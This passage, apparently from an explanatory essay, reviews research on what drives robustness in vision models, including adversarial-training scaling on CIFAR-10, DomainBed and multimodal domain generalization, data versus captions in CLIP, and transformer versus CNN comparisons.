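The language results suggest that some of the progress credited to vision methods may come from better images, or from increasing returns to older designs as budgets grew. Direct evidence from vision is thinner. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy applied modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and more than halved its error without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer with the same compute did poorly, so a team that tested only at that scale would have rejected a design whose much larger versions are among the best models on ImageNet.

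*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the original recipe for training CLIP models with an improved one at three model sizes. On most tests, increasing model size raised scores about as much with either recipe, but on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it raised them distinctly more with the improved one. Scale may therefore matter more for some robustness tests than for ordinary accuracy, though the comparison covers only three sizes, and ImageNet-A scores rise steeply with ordinary accuracy anyway.

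Their work also shows how hard it is to avoid the problem of order. They developed the recipe by making eight changes in sequence, keeping the training images and total compute fixed. Starting with low-resolution images halved the compute without reducing accuracy, and they used the freed compute to process twice as many images at each training step. Processing more images per step raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and the average over six tests, most of them robustness tests, by 1.1 points. It would have exceeded the compute limit without the earlier change in resolution, so one could attribute part of the gain to that change.

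### What 320 models show about robust accuracy

The closest equivalent for resistance to attack comes from Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and trained a model for every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Network size | four, from 36 million to 266 million parameters |
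| Loss function | standard adversarial training, or TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy |
| Activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | ReLU or GELU |
| Search steps in each training attack | 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 |
| Schedule | 100 passes, or 400 passes with weight averaging |
| Synthetic images | none or one million |

That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 320 models. Debenedetti and colleagues measured each model's robust accuracy with AutoAttack, then fitted a set of decision trees to 70% of the models to predict robust accuracy from the settings. The trees' predictions for the remaining models were accurate, and the most useful settings for prediction were the use of synthetic images, the loss function and the number of parameters.

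The settings also affected each other. The loss function and weight averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy without synthetic images, but adding those images reduced both effects and made network size matter more. How much credit a loss function deserves therefore depends on whether the developer already has the synthetic images, as in the invented example.

To measure the return on compute, the team divided the models into 19 ranges of compute, took the best robust accuracy in each range, and fitted

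robust accuracy = K × compute^0.01,

where K is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a model with 60% would reach only 61.4%. The curve fits moderately well (R² = 0.76).

This exponent is unreliable for extrapolating far, because the published value is rounded and the models cover only about a hundredfold range of compute. The published value implies that going from 60% to 70% requires about 5 million times as much compute. If the true exponent is 0.015, the factor is about 29,000, and if it is 0.005, over 20 trillion.

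The small exponent also applies only to the recipes they tried. Bartoldson and colleagues later used the same training compute as a model with 70.69% robust accuracy to train a network less than a third of the size on more images. Robust accuracy rose to 71.59%. With a larger compute budget and 500 million training images, they reached 73.71%. If the changes are counted in that order, about 0.9 points of the gain came from using the same compute differently and 2.1 from using more. They didn't report what the larger budget would have achieved with the old balance between network size and data.

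### Why predictive importance isn't causal effect

An importance score measures how useful a setting is for predicting the result, not how much the result would change if a developer changed the setting. If all 320 models had used synthetic images, that setting would have had an importance of zero because it wouldn't distinguish one model from another, even though the images would have helped just as much. Similarly, testing a wider range of network sizes would probably have made size look more important. The scores also don't show how many points a setting adds, or even whether it helps or harms.

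The effects of some training settings can't be separated. Debenedetti and colleagues used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training, only when they trained for four times as long. An improvement credited to weight averaging could therefore come from the longer training.

For the other settings, the experiment can support causal conclusions if researchers compare the models directly instead of relying on importance scores. Half of the models used synthetic images, and each has a counterpart that differs only in not using them. The average difference between the two halves estimates the effect of synthetic images in this set-up. A leaderboard doesn't allow such a comparison, because the models that use synthetic images may also be newer, larger and built by more experienced teams.

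One of the experiment's 320 models followed the recipe of a published model with 63.58% robust accuracy but reached only 59.92%, and careful checking didn't reveal why. The 3.66-point shortfall is larger than the gain Bartoldson and colleagues made over the previous record. The experiment also included only one model for each combination, so the team couldn't tell how much of the difference between two models was due to chance.

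### What a history of robustness would need

According to Epoch AI, studies of progress need each model's training compute, score and release date. Robustness leaderboards provide scores and approximate dates, but in 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues found that none of the popular robustness benchmarks took training compute into account. Outsiders can estimate training compute for some models. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, which used one family of networks and ten-step attacks, took about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Other networks or attacks would need a different constant.

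Ho and colleagues excluded about 40% of the more than 400 language models they collected because the records lacked a necessary figure. A robustness study would need even more detail. It would have to record the number of real and synthetic images, and also the quality of the synthetic ones, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that extra images help less when their quality is poor. It would also need the loss function, training schedule and number of attack steps, or their effects would all be combined in a single term for the year.

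The scores must all come from the same attack and perturbation budget and appear next to clean accuracy. The formula would also need a suitable upper limit, because Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to level off near 90%.

Even complete records would not be enough to divide the gains if the models were too similar. Bunzel reports that 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no additional training data. That is too little variation to estimate from the leaderboard how much extra data contributes to robust accuracy on ImageNet.

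Researchers could fill the gaps by copying Patel and Han's design. Five adversarial training recipes from different years, four datasets and three compute budgets would give 60 combinations. Training each three times would take 180 runs, fewer than Debenedetti and colleagues' 320. Researchers could then see, for example, what a 2018 recipe could have achieved with 2024 data. The main obstacle is computing time, since training one of Debenedetti and colleagues' largest networks on the long schedule took more than 16 days on four graphics processors. Using smaller networks would make the experiment feasible, but the resulting shares for compute, data and methods might not hold for larger ones.

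## Testing one technique at a time

Researchers can rarely tell from a historical record what one technique contributed, so they run controlled comparisons, changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. To learn whether a new loss function makes models more robust, a team trains some models with it and some without. Both groups need the same training images, network size, computing budget and test. The team must also put equal effort into tuning both, and train each version several times, because a different set of random numbers in training can be enough to change a score.

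A technique that has no effect can appear to help if it is tuned more than the ordinary method. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of one point, and developers report the best test score from 20 settings of their technique but run the ordinary method only once, the technique will appear to add about 1.9 points on average. Too few runs can also make a chance difference look like a gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point and each version gets three runs, a difference of less than about 1.1 points could be due to chance.

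### DomainBed

The best-known test of this kind concerns domain generalization, which means training a model on several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, so that it also works on a kind it wasn't trained on, such as sketches. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training images together. Its testbed, DomainBed, used seven datasets. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

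Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unfamiliar kinds of image, and the special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of them. Their ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They credit a larger network than most earlier papers had used, more varied distortion of the training images, and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline.

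DomainBed also shows how changing two things at once misleads. One of its datasets consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label, but the relationship between colour and label changes between domains. The special method in the table, invariant risk minimization, is designed to learn features that allow the same final classifier to work best in every training domain.

| Method | Settings chosen on the training domains | Settings chosen on the test domain |
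|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Tuning only the special method on the test domain would make it appear 18.2 points better. With equal tuning, the difference is −0.2 points in the first column and +11.7 in the second. The method helps here only if the developer already has labelled images from the new domain, and in that case the developer could train on them.

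Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out that the special methods could help, and some might improve with further work. They also question whether anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic pictures to recognise cartoons.

### The same question in 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the exercise for models that combine several inputs, such as video and sound. The study compared ordinary training with eight special methods on six datasets. The researchers tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, picked the best settings without using the test domain, and trained with those again using two new random seeds. In total, they trained 7,402 networks. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of the gap between ordinary training and training on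 the test domain itself that the best special method closed.

| Task and inputs | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the test domain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% | 45% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon characters (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
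| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements "marginal", which fits the second and fourth rows but not gains of five and eight points. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results makes the special methods look better than they are. The best method on kitchen actions, for example, did slightly worse than ordinary training on motor faults. But three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ordinary training on average accuracy in all ten combinations of task and inputs that the study tested with several training domains. Those combinations share datasets, so they aren't ten independent tests. Even so, the results are more favourable to special methods than DomainBed's were.

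Dong and colleagues also tested a large CLIP model, which got no training on these tasks. It scored 91.1% on the actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, 20 points above the best special method, but only 33.0% on the kitchen actions. CLIP differs from the other models in data, size and training method, so this comparison can't show which difference produced the 91.1%.

### What made CLIP robust

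OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, had much higher effective robustness (accuracy on changed images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes, including CLIP's contrastive objective, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to other images' captions.

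| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | None |
| Captions during training | Captions compared with class labels on the same photographs | Little or none |
| Wording of the class descriptions at test time | More than 100 experiments with different wordings | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
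| Contrastive objective | Image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the training images | A Flickr collection compared with ImageNet | Clear gain |

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained a small CLIP model on the photographs and this text. They also trained an ordinary classifier, which used the same image network, on the photographs and their class labels. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the CLIP model 31.5%, but on most of the changed test sets both fell roughly on the same line. Neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's models.

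They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the changed images. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness. The captions still supplied the labels, but no language model was involved.

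Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images explain nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied, unlabelled images. But because they replaced one whole collection of images with another, they couldn't tell which property of the images mattered.

### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's training images might include copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near duplicates in the web collection LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

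Researchers combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was even more similar, 8.3 million in total. The remaining collection was no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on it scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points.

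The procedure removed drawings of dogs that closely resembled a test drawing of a dog, but it left many drawings of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style in a second paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They had already removed images close to any of six test sets from an earlier collection, but at least 6.4% of what remained turned out to be renditions. They then trained CLIP models on three collections of 57 million images each and tested them on sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

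| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data. The second row controls for the possibility that selecting photographs also made the collection less varied in other ways. Putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy. The 2024 paper therefore overturns much of the 2023 one, at least for renditions. On changed photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the ordinary CLIP models, so this part of CLIP's advantage doesn't depend on renditions. The two-reference correction by Shi and colleagues suggests that it may partly reflect the use of ImageNet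 as the reference test.

### How much robustness remains

CLIP might still learn to handle an unfamiliar style by training on several others. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with controlled mixtures of styles and similar amounts of training data.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
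| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, the four styles, and sketches of objects that aren't possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| Photographs, the four styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety alone closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, so CLIP can partly extend what it has learned to a new style. Adding sketches of some of the possible answers, but not of the tested objects, gave 28.1%, slightly worse than adding no sketches. The model may have learned that sketches show only the objects that were sketched in its training data. The benefit of variety also depends on the style. On very simple line drawings from a game, a model trained on a varied mixture got 50.7% right for objects it had been trained on in that style, and 1.7% for other objects.

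Kempf and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ordinary classifiers. These became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP remained more robust. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions make no difference. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richer information in captions may explain CLIP's lead.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with DINO, a method that learns from images alone. The original CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats, and the original DINO 384 million, so differences between the released models could come from the amount of training rather than from language. The researchers therefore trained both methods on the same 10 million images, with the same network and number of passes. With a final layer trained on labelled images, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet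 and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, almost the same drop. But CLIP was much better at distinguishing car models, scoring 74.7% compared with DINO's 54.1%.

Captions thus greatly affected what the model could distinguish but had no effect on its robustness to this shift. The comparison used the same learning rate for both methods, which may have suited one better than the other. The evidence is strong that training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, though captions may also contribute to a smaller degree.

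### Transformers and convolutional networks

Researchers have also disagreed about which network designs are more robust. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer uses attention to relate patches of the image to each other. Several early studies reported that transformers were more robust, but they often compared models that differed in size and training recipe.

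In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size on ImageNet alone, using matched training recipes. The ResNet-50 then resisted adversarial attacks about as well as the transformer. The transformer kept its lead on unfamiliar images, which the team attributed mostly to its design. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) responded in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* by adding features of transformers other than attention to convolutional networks. Their networks divided the image into patches, used larger filters, and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. These changes made them at least as robust as transformers on unfamiliar images.

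Attention is therefore not necessary for the transformer's advantage. A transformer combines several design choices, and even a comparison with matched training recipes changes several of them at once. Hesse and colleagues compared the same networks trained in two ways and found that the training recipe alone can matter a great deal.

For CLIP, network design seems to matter little. According to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI found in its tests that neither the type nor the size of the network affected CLIP's effective robustness. Kempf and colleagues got consistent results with a ResNet-50 and two kinds of transformer.

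### Whether small ImageNet gains carry over

New methods often beat their predecessors on ImageNet by about a point. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) examined whether such gains also appear on similar datasets. They took 12 released ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet images by a different method that needs no labels. They added a final layer trained on the labels to each network, then tested the networks on five variants of the ImageNet test set.

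| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% | 21.1% |

Across all 12 methods, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2 and on the original images with corrected labels. The correlation was about 0.6 with accuracy on the other three variants (renditions, sketches and the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A). DINO beat MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 6.9 on sketches.

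The 0.99 mostly reflects the large differences between the best and worst methods, so it doesn't show that small gains carry over. The published scores contain 13 pairs of methods that differ by 0.1 to 1.0 points on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, six of these pairs kept their order, six reversed and one tied, which is what chance would give. All 52 pairs with a larger difference kept their order. On sketches, seven of the 13 close pairs reversed. Ten of the other 52 also reversed, and each of those ten involved DINO or SwAV. A one-point lead on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a method is better, even on photographs collected in nearly the same way.

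Ozbulak and colleagues used one released network per method, and the developers had trained these networks differently. The study therefore can't show whether MoCo's lead on sketches comes from the method itself, its training schedule or luck.

### Interactions, scale and private data

An experiment that changes one technique measures its effect in one setting, and that effect may depend on everything else. In the experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, the effect of the loss function depended on the use of synthetic images. Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but the number of training runs grows quickly. Five possible causes, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, or 96 training runs if each is run three times. Training the original CLIP took about 73,000 graphics-processor hours, according to Liu and colleagues, so 96 such runs would take about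 7 million hours, or 800 years, on one processor.

Researchers therefore work with smaller models, whose results may not hold for large ones. The CLIP model that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs with captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. Captions might add robustness only when there are hundreds of millions of them. The evidence on renditions is stronger here, because the relative loss from removing them stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. Much larger matched comparisons are possible when the data are public. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares CLIP with image-only training on the same 2 billion images.

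OpenAI hasn't released the 400 million images it used to train CLIP, so researchers trying to explain CLIP's robustness have had to use models trained on other collections. A model with the same design trained on LAION-400M has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as OpenAI's (62.9% compared with 63.4%), but Mayilvahanan and colleagues report 49.4% on sketches for the LAION model and 42.3% for OpenAI's. On ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model does better, at 31.4% compared with 21.6%. Findings about one collection may therefore not apply to the other, and only OpenAI could remove the sketches from its own collection and retrain CLIP.
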